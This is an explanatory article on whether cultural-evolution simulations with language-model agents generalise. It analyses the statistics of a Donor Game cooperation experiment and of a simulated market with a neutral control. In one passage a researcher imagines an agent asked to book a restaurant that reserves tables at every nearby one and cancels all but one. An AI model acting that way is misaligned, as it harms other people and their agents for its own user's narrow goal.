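# External validity of cultural-evolution simulations with language-model agents

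## What these simulations are and what external validity asks of them

Cultural-evolution simulations with language-model agents are computer experiments in which many copies of a language model play a simple game and pass strategies or words to one another. In some designs, agents stay or drop out according to their scores. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers use these experiments to study whether groups of agents come to cooperate or share conventions. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where it was found. For these simulations, it depends on whether what happens among a dozen agents in a small game also happens among people, or among AI agents in real-world use.

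A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly with a prompt (the text the model receives), some memory and a set of possible actions. On each turn, the program assembles a prompt from the rules of the game, the agent's current strategy and whatever the agent is allowed to know about its partner. The program then extracts an action from the model's reply, updates the scores and starts the next turn. The model doesn't change during the experiment, so anything an agent learns is kept as text that the program stores and adds to later prompts. This is why a strategy can pass from one agent to another by copying.

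In classical agent-based models, which predate language models, the modeller writes every rule by hand. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, give the example of an economic agent that buys a resource once the price and its own need reach set levels. A language-model agent has no such rules. It deals with others in ordinary language, which makes its behaviour easier to compare with people's, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. However, nobody wrote down why it acts as it does. The causes lie in numerical weights that are set during training and that no one can simply read.

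### Variation, transmission and selection

"Evolution" has a specific meaning in this work. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents' contribution to future generations correlates with that of their offspring. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and noted that a population would still evolve if the correlation came from culture. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, restate the principles for ideas and behaviour as variation, transmission and selection, and their simulation has a part that produces each.

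Variation comes from the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each next word. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word, so agents with the same prompt would write much the same strategy. Vallinder and Hughes set the temperature to 0.8, so their agents start with different strategies. Transmission happens through each new agent's prompt, which contains the strategies and final scores of the agents that survived the previous generation, along with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of its own. Selection happens after each generation, when the program keeps only the half of the agents with the most resources.

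Vallinder and Hughes argue that deployed agents meet the same conditions. The agents run on different models and prompts, behaviour passes from an older model to its successor or between agents that exchange text, and users and companies favour the agents that do their task well. A generation boundary in the simulation then represents the moment when users replace a poor agent, or a provider changes the agent's prompt or underlying model. Vallinder and Hughes call this boundary highly idealised, since real users and companies do not all switch on the same day.

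Satisfying the three conditions settles less than one might expect. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, first corrects a detail: the trait has to be heritable, while fitness (roughly, the number of offspring) need not be. A more serious difficulty concerns inheritance that leans in one direction. The Price equation makes it visible, by splitting the change in the average of a trait Z from one generation to the next into two parts:

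ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Here w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance term measures the effect of selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term measures the effect of copying alone. It is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent has. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The wealthier leave more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents, but some are slightly poorer than their parents. In his version, selection raises the average by about 0.11 and biased inheritance lowers it by the same amount, so the population stays exactly as it was even though all three conditions hold.

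The opposite case, in which there is no selection, matters more for language models. The covariance term is then zero, but the average can still change. A model asked to modify a strategy may make it slightly more generous each time, regardless of the scores. This rewriting bias could raise cooperation over the generations, so a rise is not by itself evidence that selection caused it.

Two designs recur in this literature. In a generational cooperation game, agents decide each round how much to give to others at a cost to themselves. Vallinder and Hughes use the Donor Game, in which one player gives up resources and a partner receives double the amount. Low scorers leave at the end of each generation, and newcomers write their own strategies after seeing those of the survivors. The second design, a convention-forming game, does not require generations. It is usually the naming game, which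 pairs agents at random and rewards them for choosing the same word. All the agents stay, and words spread or die out as agents reuse those that have worked for them before.

### Internal and external validity

The methodologist Donald Campbell first defined internal and external validity in 1957. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) wrote that internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment, and called it the minimum needed to interpret any experiment. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect generalises to. In a cooperation game, internal validity might depend on whether selection, rather than a rewriting bias, raised the donations in these runs. External validity would then depend on whether selection would still raise them with another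 model, prompt or game, or outside games altogether.

Campbell and Stanley warned that features that increase internal validity often reduce external validity, and vice versa. In these simulations, giving every agent the same model, a single game and a fixed replacement date makes causes easier to trace but makes the simulation less like any real deployment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists similar simplifications. Tests of one agent in isolation miss behavior that appears only in groups, and giving an agent only a few actions hides its inability to decide when and how to use its tools once it has many. Adding detail only partly solves the problem, because a more detailed simulation is more like a realistic system in general but harder to calibrate to any one deployment.

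Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, later widened the definitions and added that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs. Their opening example is Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The horse did tap the right answers, but the inference that it could do arithmetic was wrong, because it was responding to cues from the people around it. To ask whether a simulation is externally valid, one therefore has to specify which conclusion somebody is drawing from it, and about whom.

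### Human societies and deployed agents

Papers in this field draw conclusions about two different target populations. One is human society. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, simulations of artificial agents have usually been used to test hypotheses about human behaviour where experiments on people are difficult or costly. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) deals with this use, in which the agents are proxies for individual people and the researcher reads the outcome at the level of the group. The other target is the population of AI agents that companies and individuals use. Vallinder and Hughes are concerned with this second target, and say that they aim to anticipate the deployment of AI systems, not to do agent-based modelling. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and want societies of AI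 agents to be studied in their own right.

Agents used as proxies for people have to resemble people, which can be tested against human data. When the agents are instead a sample of deployed agents, they are already the right kind of thing and may even have the same weights, so the question is whether the sample is representative. It mostly is not by the standard of Lee and colleagues, who require the members of an AI agent society to pursue their own objectives, live under shared rules, decide for themselves, and interact in large numbers over a long time. They find that existing systems have only some of these properties.

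The two targets are easy to confuse. Lee and colleagues cite a convention experiment by Ashery and colleagues as evidence about AI agents, and in particular as a reason to doubt that aligning each agent separately will align a population of them. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, cite the same experiment as one reason for optimism about simulating human societies, and then ask whether the conventions reflect social dynamics or regularities in the training data. Both readings may be defensible, but they need different evidence.

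The same flaw can make a simulation unsuitable for one of these uses but not the other. Wu and colleagues describe a tendency of language models to behave as an "average persona", with less variety than real people show. In their example, a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, OpenAI's GPT-4 reproduced the popular human answers of 33, 50 and 66 but gave the less popular numbers far more rarely than people do. The simulation therefore gives the wrong distribution of human guesses. A researcher studying how a fleet of GPT-4 agents would guess can still treat the narrow spread as a finding, because the fleet would have it too, provided that all the agents run on that one model with similar prompts. Vallinder and Hughes, whose populations each ran on a single model, think mixed populations are far more likely in practice.

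Simulations of human populations often show too little variation between agents, and researchers often don't check for it. Of 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared their agents with some human or observational baseline. All 14 checked whether the averages agreed, but only nine looked at the spread, and most of those nine found it narrower than among people. Wu and colleagues still think such simulations can support qualitative conclusions about groups, but they advise caution with proportions and frequencies.

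### Four kinds of claim

Whether a result is enough evidence also depends on the kind of claim being made. Zhao and colleagues distinguish claims that a simulation can generate a phenomenon (capability), claims about how the phenomenon comes about (explanation), and claims about what will happen (prediction). Comparison between models is a fourth kind, since Vallinder and Hughes offer their set-up as the basis for a benchmark.

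The easiest claim to establish is that something can happen, and one sound run may be enough. The run shows that one set of conditions is sufficient for the phenomenon, but not how many other conditions would also produce it. It is harder to show that something cannot happen. A few failures under one prompt do not prove that a model cannot cooperate, because it might cooperate under another. Vallinder and Hughes say that their experiments falsify the idea that language models are universally capable of evolving human-like cooperation. They did not search widely over prompts, so it is safer to say that some models did not evolve such cooperation in this set-up.

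Explaining why something happens takes more, because a simulation can produce the right output by the wrong means. Zhao and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who notes that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, though most people don't multiply that way. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) argues that a simulation of people may likewise reproduce the overall course of cooperation in a group without showing what caused it or what an intervention would do. This is less of a problem when the target is deployed agents, because the simulated and deployed agents may have the same internal mechanisms. The mechanisms around the agents still need real counterparts, so someone has to replace low-scoring agents in deployment, and new agents have to get access to the survivors' strategies.

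Claims about which model does better look more robust than claims about amounts, because a ranking survives if a crude game distorts every model's behaviour equally. But Vallinder and Hughes expect unequal distortion, since a prompt may suit one model better than another and a given game may be more common in one model's training data. Findings on cooperation already conflict. Wu and colleagues contrast the work of Fontana and colleagues, in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with partners who defected up to 30 per cent of the time, with that of Akata and colleagues, who saw models defect for good after one betrayal. Fontana and colleagues also found the newer Llama 3 markedly more exploitative. A ranking therefore applies to particular versions of the models and may not hold for later ones.

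Claims about how much of something will occur are the hardest to support. The review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) classes precise numerical prediction as methodologically unsupported because the models are sensitive to prompts, drift randomly and have hidden skews in their output. Prediction does not always require an explanation. Zhao and colleagues note that a barometer forecasts the weather without causing it, and people trust it because they have checked it against the weather many times. A forecast of how often deployed agents will cooperate would need a comparable record, and no such record exists for a new rule or a new kind of agent.

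### Five recurrent weaknesses

Five weaknesses come up again and again in these simulations, and the experiment of Vallinder and Hughes is open to all of them.

- Prompt wording: experimenters typically try one phrasing or a few, although another phrasing of the same rules can change what the agents do.
- Textbook knowledge: the games are classics, so a model may have met their rules, standard solutions and published results in training and may simply reproduce them.
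- Small groups: with twelve agents in a population, chance weighs heavily, and there is little room for subgroups or for strangers whose reputation nobody knows.
- Few runs: agents within a run influence one another, so the independent unit is the whole run, and five runs of a model amount to five observations.
- Short runs: ten generations may show cooperation appearing but cannot show whether it would last for a hundred.

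## The Donor Game experiment and what five runs can show

Vallinder and Hughes's experiment tests whether a population of language-model agents can develop indirect reciprocity, which means helping someone because of how they treated others. Their December 2024 paper and the newest published version, a three-page conference abstract from May 2025, both report five runs for each of the same three models.

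A donor in this game gets nothing back from the agent it helps, so giving pays only if other agents notice and reward it later. Game theorists have worked out when such an arrangement can last. In the simplest rule, donors help anyone whose record of past giving is good enough. Vallinder and Hughes cite the condition under which free riders cannot take over a population that follows this rule:

qb > c

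Here c is what the donor gives up, b is what the recipient gains, and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. In this game b is twice c, so donors need to know the record more than half the time.

The simple rule can fail because agents who give to everybody do just as well as those who follow it, as long as there are no free riders. Agents who give to everybody can therefore spread, and free riders can then exploit them. Under the rules that last, an agent that refuses to give to a known free rider keeps its good reputation. To apply such a rule, a donor has to know what the recipient did and how the recipient's partner had behaved before that.

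### The rules of the game

Each run starts with twelve agents holding 10 units each. The program splits them into six donor-recipient pairs, and roles swap in the next round. A game lasts twelve rounds, but the prompt omits this number so agents cannot plan to stop giving at the end.

Before deciding, the donor sees a short history, which Vallinder and Hughes call a trace. In round four, a donor might read that its recipient gave 60 per cent of its resources to agent B in round three, that B gave 50 per cent to agent C in round two, and that C gave 50 per cent to agent D in round one. The trace goes back at most three rounds, and there is none in round one.

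Whoever receives in the last round has an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice from a fresh start, with every agent ending one game as a recipient. The six agents with the highest average score across the two games survive. A run lasts ten generations. Agents compete only with others in their own population, so making everybody richer does not improve an agent's rank. A generous agent can therefore expect to survive only if the others direct their donations towards generous agents.

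Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would stop agents from returning favours directly. This is impossible with the numbers they give. If everyone plays every round and alternates between giving and receiving, the agents form two fixed groups of six, so each agent has only six possible partners for twelve rounds. The error probably matters little, because the donation prompt doesn't list past partners, so an agent could recognise a benefactor only if its own name appeared in the trace.

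### Results for the three models

The three models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all released in May or June 2024. Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average resources agents hold at the end of the game. The maximum is 30,720 units, which a population reaches if every donor always gives everything.

Only Claude's average over the five runs rose from generation to generation. Cooperation grew in three of the Claude runs but not in the other two. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed. All five GPT-4o runs declined, but only slightly because they started so low. In the podcast interview *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution put the final averages at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a few hundred for Gemini and close to zero for GPT-4o.

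The strategies changed too. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40 per cent in the first round and afterwards the average of the three donations in the trace, within limits of 10 and 70 per cent. A tenth-generation Claude agent started at 62 per cent and then gave a weighted average of the donations in the trace plus 19 per cent, up to a cap of 89. Donations would stay at 40 per cent for the whole game if every agent followed the earlier strategy, but under the later one the added 19 per cent would raise them from 62 per cent to the cap within three or four rounds. The later strategy also included a rule to raise donations in the final 14 per cent of rounds, which had no effect because the agent didn't know how long the game would last and so couldn't identify those rounds.

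GPT-4o's strategies moved the other way. One first-generation agent opened by donating 20 per cent, and two tenth-generation agents opened with 6 per cent and 1 per cent. Gemini's agents mostly avoided numbers and described "moderate" donations in both the first and last generations.

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for the rise in Claude's donations. Claude agents may start out more generous, they may be better at punishing free riders, or new Claude agents may write more generous strategies than the ones they read. The design cannot rule out the last explanation, the rewriting bias, so *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a condition without selection. The figures that bear on these explanations come from each model's best run, in which donations rose by an average of 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65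 per cent for GPT-4o. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because it comes only from the best runs. The run with the highest final score is likely to have risen steeply, so its growth rate overstates that of a typical run. And if the more generous half had a 50 per cent chance of surviving each generation, it would still survive in at least six of ten generations in 38 per cent of runs.

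### Punishment and other variations

In a second version of the game, a donor can spend some of its own resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Researchers have found in laboratory experiments that this kind of punishment can help people keep cooperating. When Vallinder and Hughes added it, Claude's average score rose, Gemini's fell sharply, and GPT-4o's changed little. They conclude that Claude can make use of punishment while the other two models cannot.

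The punishment rates make this reading doubtful. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent. With six pairs, twelve rounds, two games per generation, ten generations and five runs, each model had 7,200 encounters, so Claude agents punished about four times in total and Gemini agents more than a thousand times. Four punishments can hardly have raised Claude's average directly. The threat of punishment may have raised it, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them. The second set of five runs may also have scored higher than the first by chance. Running the game with the warning but without any means of punishing would help distinguish these explanations.

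Gemini's losses are easier to explain. Each unit an agent spends on punishment destroys two more, so the population loses three.

Vallinder and Hughes also changed two settings of the basic game. With a multiplier of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, cooperation still grew in Claude populations, hardly changed in Gemini populations and fell in GPT-4o populations. Cutting the trace from three steps to one had a larger effect, reducing Claude's improvement and eliminating Gemini's weak one.

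Vallinder and Hughes leave open the possibility that the longer trace just gave agents more information about how generous the population was, rather than helping them distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones, as the theory requires. Hughes favoured this simpler account when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution. In preliminary tests, Claude agents seemed to treat a recipient who had refused to give to a free rider no better than a free rider. If that holds up, Claude populations cooperated without the kind of rule that is supposed to keep cooperation stable.

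### Why the score exaggerates differences

Donations double and then double again when the recipient passes them on, so small differences in generosity grow over twelve rounds. A simplified population shows how much. Suppose that every donor always gives the same fraction f of what it holds, and write Dₙ for the holdings of a donor in round n. The donors of round n + 1 were the recipients of round n. They hold what they kept when they last gave, in round n − 1, plus the doubled gift they have just received:

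Dₙ₊₁ = 2f·Dₙ + (1 − f)·Dₙ₋₁

After a few rounds, holdings grow by a nearly constant factor g per round. Substituting gⁿ for Dₙ gives g² = 2fg + (1 − f), and the positive solution is

g = f + √(f² + 1 − f)

g is 1 when nobody gives anything, so nothing grows, and 2 when everybody gives everything. The formula leaves out the first few rounds, before growth settles, so the last column below is calculated round by round for all twelve rounds, with each agent starting with 10 units.

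| Share that every donor gives | Growth factor per round | Average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 19 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 37 |
| 45% | 1.32 | 259 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 394 |
| 55% | 1.42 | 604 |
| 80% | 1.72 | 5,413 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 30,720 |

The last row matches the maximum that Vallinder and Hughes give. A population that donates 55 per cent instead of 45 gives away a share 1.2 times as large and ends up 2.3 times as rich. With 80 per cent instead of 20, the share is four times as large and the population ends up about 146 times as rich.

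The table can also be read in reverse to estimate donation rates from scores. Claude's 3,000 to 5,000 units are far below 30,720, but they correspond to steady donations of roughly 73 to 79 per cent. Gemini's few hundred units correspond to between 40 and 50 per cent. These conversions are only approximate because real agents vary their donations from round to round, but the models' donations still differ far less than their scores.

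Another problem is that the richest run dominates when the scores of several runs are averaged. If five populations donate 45, 45, 50, 55 and 80 per cent, their average donation is 55 per cent, and a population donating that much would score 604 units. But their average score is about 1,386 units, more than twice the score of any run except the richest. A plot of average scores over five runs may therefore mostly reflect one run. Averaging the donations or the logarithms of the scores would avoid this. Ranking the runs by score still gives the same order as ranking them by generosity, since more generous populations always end up richer in this calculation.

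Because of the same effect, scores cannot be compared between versions of the game. A population that gives 50 per cent ends with about 22 times as much under a multiplier of 3 as under a multiplier of 2. The tests with other multipliers can show whether cooperation rises or falls over the generations, but a higher score in one of these tests does not mean the agents gave more.

### Three successes in five runs

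Vallinder and Hughes write in their discussion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but they note in their results section that success was not guaranteed. Claude populations succeeded in three of five runs, and five runs are too few to estimate the general success rate precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, excluding only success rates that would make a result this extreme very unlikely. Under the same settings, Claude populations might therefore fail most of the time or almost never.

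GPT-4o had no successes in five runs, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 52 per cent. The difference between the two models also doesn't look secure if one only counts successes. If three successes were distributed at random among the ten runs, all three would be in Claude's runs one time in twelve.

The evidence is much better that the models differed in generosity from the start. Claude's first generations gave between 44 and 54 per cent on average, and even 44 per cent would bring a population to about 240 units. The plot of the GPT-4o runs ends at 40 units. If all five Claude runs outrank all five GPT-4o runs, as these figures suggest for the first generation, chance alone would produce that order once in 252 times. But this difference existed before any selection. Five runs are enough to show that Claude agents gave more than GPT-4o agents under this prompt, but they are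 much weaker evidence that the two models evolve differently.

To explain why two Claude runs failed, Vallinder and Hughes also suggest a threshold of initial cooperation below which a population is bound to end in mutual defection. The three successful runs had first-generation donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, while the two failures had 44 and 47 per cent. Chance alone would make the two lowest runs the failures one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two runs from five. Vallinder and Hughes also seem to have formed the hypothesis after seeing the runs, which makes the pattern even less surprising.

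Even a real pattern would not require a threshold. The same order would appear if each extra point of early generosity made success slightly more likely. According to Vallinder and Hughes, Claude's initial generosity in its best run was not much higher than Gemini's, yet cooperation never grew in the same way in Gemini populations. A threshold would therefore have to differ between models, or something else would also have to matter. An experimenter could test for a threshold by writing the first generation's strategies by hand, so that some populations start at 45 per cent generosity and others at 55, and then running each kind many times.

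The supplement plots ten more Claude runs under the same settings, which could provide a better test than the original five, but the paper neither counts the successes among them nor lists their first-generation donations. If adding them left the success rate at three in five, with nine of fifteen runs succeeding, the interval would narrow to about 32 to 84 per cent, which is still wide. The ten runs would be more useful for testing the threshold, because it was not derived from them. If four of them failed and those four had the lowest first-generation donations, the probability of that pattern arising by chance would be only one in 210.

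### How many runs would be enough

The experiment is small, even though each model made 7,200 donation decisions and each run involved 66 different agents, twelve at the start and six more in each of the nine later generations. The agents in a run influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. A few stingy agents in the first generation could lower donations for the rest of the run.

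Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in the same household. They estimate the effective sample size as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of individuals, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how alike members of the same group are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. Five runs contain 330 agents. With ρ at 0.5, they carry as much information as about ten independent agents, and with ρ at 1, as much as five. Vallinder and Hughes do not report ρ, but the wide gap between Claude's successful and failed runs suggests that it was high. The safe course is to treat each run as one observation.

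The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. Suppose one model's populations have a true success rate of 60 per cent and another's have a rate of 20 per cent. With five runs per model, an exact test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect this difference about one time in seven. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 28 runs per model. If the true rates were 60 and 40 per cent, it would take about 107 runs per model.

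Comparing models by how much their agents donate takes fewer runs than comparing them by how many runs succeed, because a count of successes leaves out how far donations rose or fell in each run. Claude's first-generation donations had a standard deviation of about four percentage points between runs. If other models vary as much, about twelve runs per model would probably be enough to detect a difference of five points, and five runs would be enough to detect a difference of eight or nine.

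More runs would have been relatively inexpensive. A run cost $10.21 for Claude, $6.90 for GPT-4o and $0.09 for Gemini. At those prices, comparing Claude and GPT-4o would have cost about $480 with 28 runs each and about $1,830 with 107 runs each. The original runs cannot be repeated exactly, because not every provider let Vallinder and Hughes control the randomness in the models' outputs, but anyone can add new runs with the published code.

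### Newer models and other follow-ups

In early 2025, Hughes invited listeners of The Cognitive Revolution to repeat the experiment with other models, and said that switching models takes little more than changing an access key. No published study seems to have repeated the same Donor Game with models from 2025 or 2026 yet. Studies of newer models have also changed the design of the game.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to the Donor Game experiment. It also follows populations of twelve agents under selection, but they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the Donor Game. The paper takes this as a sign that a model's generation matters as well as its developer. That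 may be right, but the game and the method of selection also changed, so the comparison cannot show which change moved OpenAI's model from last to first. Even so, the 2024 ranking is no guide to how these companies' current models would behave.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested newer models in a reputation game in which five agents change partners after every round and both partners choose simultaneously whether to give. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned that defecting would gain it one unit now but lose it up to five in each later round in which it was a recipient, and it cooperated. It described cooperation as a "subgame perfect equilibrium", meaning a plan that no player would want to abandon at any point. A model that reasons like this might cooperate from the first generation, leaving little for selection to improve.

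Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that he also tried mixing the three original models, starting with four agents of each kind and adding two of each in every later generation. The mixed population scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. He thinks the GPT-4o agents first profited from the generosity of the others, who then became less generous. This was a single variation described in conversation, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason to run the experiment properly. It suggests that averaging the results of uniform populations does not predict the result of a mixed one.

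Both researchers treat the work as preliminary. In *Cultural Evolution and Cooperation in AI Agents*, a recorded talk, Vallinder calls the results initial findings and argues for more extensive benchmarks. When the host of the interview asked how small experiments relate to outcomes in whole societies, Hughes called this the question of external validity and cited the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom as an example. Ostrom studied how the Swiss village of Törbel had managed its shared pastures under rules that go back to 1517, and later used laboratory experiments to find out which features of such arrangements matter. She already knew that the cooperation existed outside the laboratory, whereas the Donor Game experiment has no comparable record of deployed agents to build on. Hughes thinks the next step should be to let people play alongside the agents, to see how each influences the other.

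### Whether failure shows inability

Vallinder and Hughes say their experiments falsify the claim that language models are universally capable of evolving human-like cooperation. Whether they do depends on what the claim means. If it means that every model will evolve cooperation in every setting, one failure refutes it, so Claude's two failed runs would be enough, as would GPT-4o's five. But hardly anyone would defend a claim that strong. Failure under one prompt does not refute the weaker claim that every model can evolve cooperation in some setting. "Human-like" is also hard to assess, because no human group played this version of the game for comparison.

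Vallinder's informal trials with other prompts give the claim some support. He told The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-4o agents cooperated when he instructed them to, and that they gave much more when he assigned all of them the same cooperative personality. Mild hints about the benefits of cooperation had surprisingly little effect. He did not see GPT-4o's cooperation grow over the generations with any of these prompts. He added that the trials were not systematic, and an agent that already gives nearly everything has no room to improve. The trials show that GPT-4o agents can cooperate, but not whether a population of them could learn to.

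Hughes offered a different defence, which is stronger for anyone interested in deployed agents. He expects people to give their agents instructions much like the one in the experiment, such as to make as much money as possible or to book a good restaurant. An agent told to book a good restaurant might reserve a table at every one nearby and cancel all but one. Few users will also ask their agents to be considerate of other people's agents, and Hughes doubts that a general instruction to cooperate would help, because what counts as cooperative changes with the situation. On this view, what GPT-4o does under an ordinary prompt matters much more than whether it could cooperate under an ideal one.

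That argument supports a claim about how models tend to behave, not about what they can do. It also depends on whether the experiment's prompt is ordinary. Few people would word a request to book a restaurant the way the prompt was worded, with an instruction for agents to maximise their own units and a warning that only the best-performing half would survive.

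## Separating selection from the model's habits of rewriting

Cooperation can rise in a simulation because of selection or because the model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, a rewriting bias that some papers call mutation bias. The two causes lead to different predictions about deployed agents. Selection should spread cooperation wherever generous agents do better than stingy ones, while a rewriting bias should spread it only where the model doing the rewriting has that bias, even if generous agents do no better.

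### Signs of rewriting bias in the Donor Game

In their best Claude run, Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read. In their best GPT-4o run, new agents often gave less. They call this evidence anecdotal, but a small bias would be enough to explain their results. Half the agents are new in each generation. If the survivors give what the whole population gave before, newcomers who give 8.7 per cent more than that raise the average by 4.35 per cent, which is the entire growth per generation in the best Claude run. For GPT-4o, newcomers who give 3.3 per cent less would explain the entire decline. Even smaller differences might be enough, because many strategies respond to what others have given, so generous newcomers would make the survivors more generous too.

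This responsiveness also makes the bias hard to measure from the recorded games. An agent that matches the donations in its partner's trace gives more when the population becomes more generous, even though its strategy hasn't changed. Vallinder and Hughes say that a rigorous test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, and they leave this for future work. The experimenter would place each newcomer's and each survivor's strategy among the same opponents and compare the resulting donations.

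If newcomers wrote more generous strategies, that test would still not show whether they did so out of blind habit or because they inferred from the survivors' scores that generosity scored well. Unlike a blind habit, the inference should reverse in a game where generosity scores badly. An experimenter could separate the two by choosing survivors at random and showing newcomers the scores in only some runs. At the prices Vallinder and Hughes paid, ten Claude runs of each kind would have cost about $200 in total.

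### A market with a neutral control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, includes a neutral control that keeps copying and variation but removes selection. In every round, twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, receive the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differ only in their system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each problem. The researchers ran each of three conditions ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

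All the prompts descend from a two-sentence prompt, which tells the model that it works for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number. The program makes each new prompt by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite an existing one "with variation", and allows it to add or remove sentences and constraints. The request doesn't mention accuracy, cost or success. The agents have no memory and never learn how the market pays them, so they cannot adapt by reasoning about it.

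In the two markets, an agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer. The accuracy market fines it 500 units for a wrong answer, so it has to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. The token market has no fine for errors but charges one unit for each token the agent writes (a token is a word or part of a word), so an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt, and the program replaces it with one whose prompt is a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The neutral control has no money. Each round, the program removes two random agents and replaces them with agents whose prompts are rewritten from those of random parents.

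| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The average agent in the token market was still spending 60 units more per round than it earned, so the populations had probably not finished adapting. Their prompts had already changed drastically, though. One late prompt begins "You are a silent calculator", while prompts from the accuracy market tell the agent to work step by step and check its calculations.

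### Three changes out of four

Accuracy and token use changed in both markets, and all four changes were statistically significant when Pilgrim and colleagues compared the first round with the last. But the neutral control populations also became more accurate and wordier, so a change between rounds is not enough to show an effect of selection. The right comparison is between the markets' final rounds and the control's final round.

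By that comparison, selection accounts for three changes. Final accuracy was 94 per cent in the accuracy market and 10 per cent in the token market, against 67 per cent in the control, and agents in the token market used 160 tokens, against 383 in the control. The rise in token use in the accuracy market can't be attributed to selection, because the control reached 383 tokens without any selection, and ten runs per condition are too few to distinguish that figure reliably from the accuracy market's 443.

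Selection can cause a change that the market does not reward. Errors had no effect on an agent's success in the token market, but accuracy collapsed there because selection favored short answers, and agents that write less working also make more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was almost as strong within the neutral control. Something similar could happen in a cooperation game if generosity were correlated with another trait that raised an agent's score.

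The control shows what happens without selection, but not how much rewriting contributes when selection is also at work. Subtracting the control's change from the market's therefore cannot establish that selection caused 28 points of the rise in accuracy and rewriting caused 29. Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the Price equation's term for copying. In a market, the model rewrites the prompts of the most profitable agents, which may change differently from the control's randomly chosen prompts.

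The amount of rewriting also differed. The program replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round in the accuracy market, 1.99 in the token market and exactly two in the control. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two so that the control would have at least as much turnover as the markets. Any rewriting bias therefore had many more chances to affect the control than the accuracy market. This makes the case for selection on accuracy stronger than the bare comparison suggests, and it may be one reason the case for selection on token use failed.

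### What the lineages add

Each new prompt has one parent, so Pilgrim and colleagues could trace every final agent back to one of the twenty founders in its run. On average, 6.7 founding lineages survived in the control, 5.1 in the accuracy market and 1.3 in the token market. The largest lineage made up 32 per cent of the final population in the control, 47 per cent in the accuracy market and 93 per cent in the token market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

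Lineage losses in the markets need to be compared with the control, because random replacement alone eliminated about two-thirds of the lineages. The token market lost many more lineages than the control with almost the same turnover, so faster replacement cannot explain the difference. The accuracy market also lost more lineages than the control, even though it replaced fewer than half as many agents as the control had.

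Some agents left many more descendants than others, but this does not show that they had better prompts. The program draws parents only from the five most profitable agents, which would concentrate descent to some extent even if profits were a matter of luck. The lineages therefore need to be interpreted together with the change in behaviour, and in the token market the two results are consistent.

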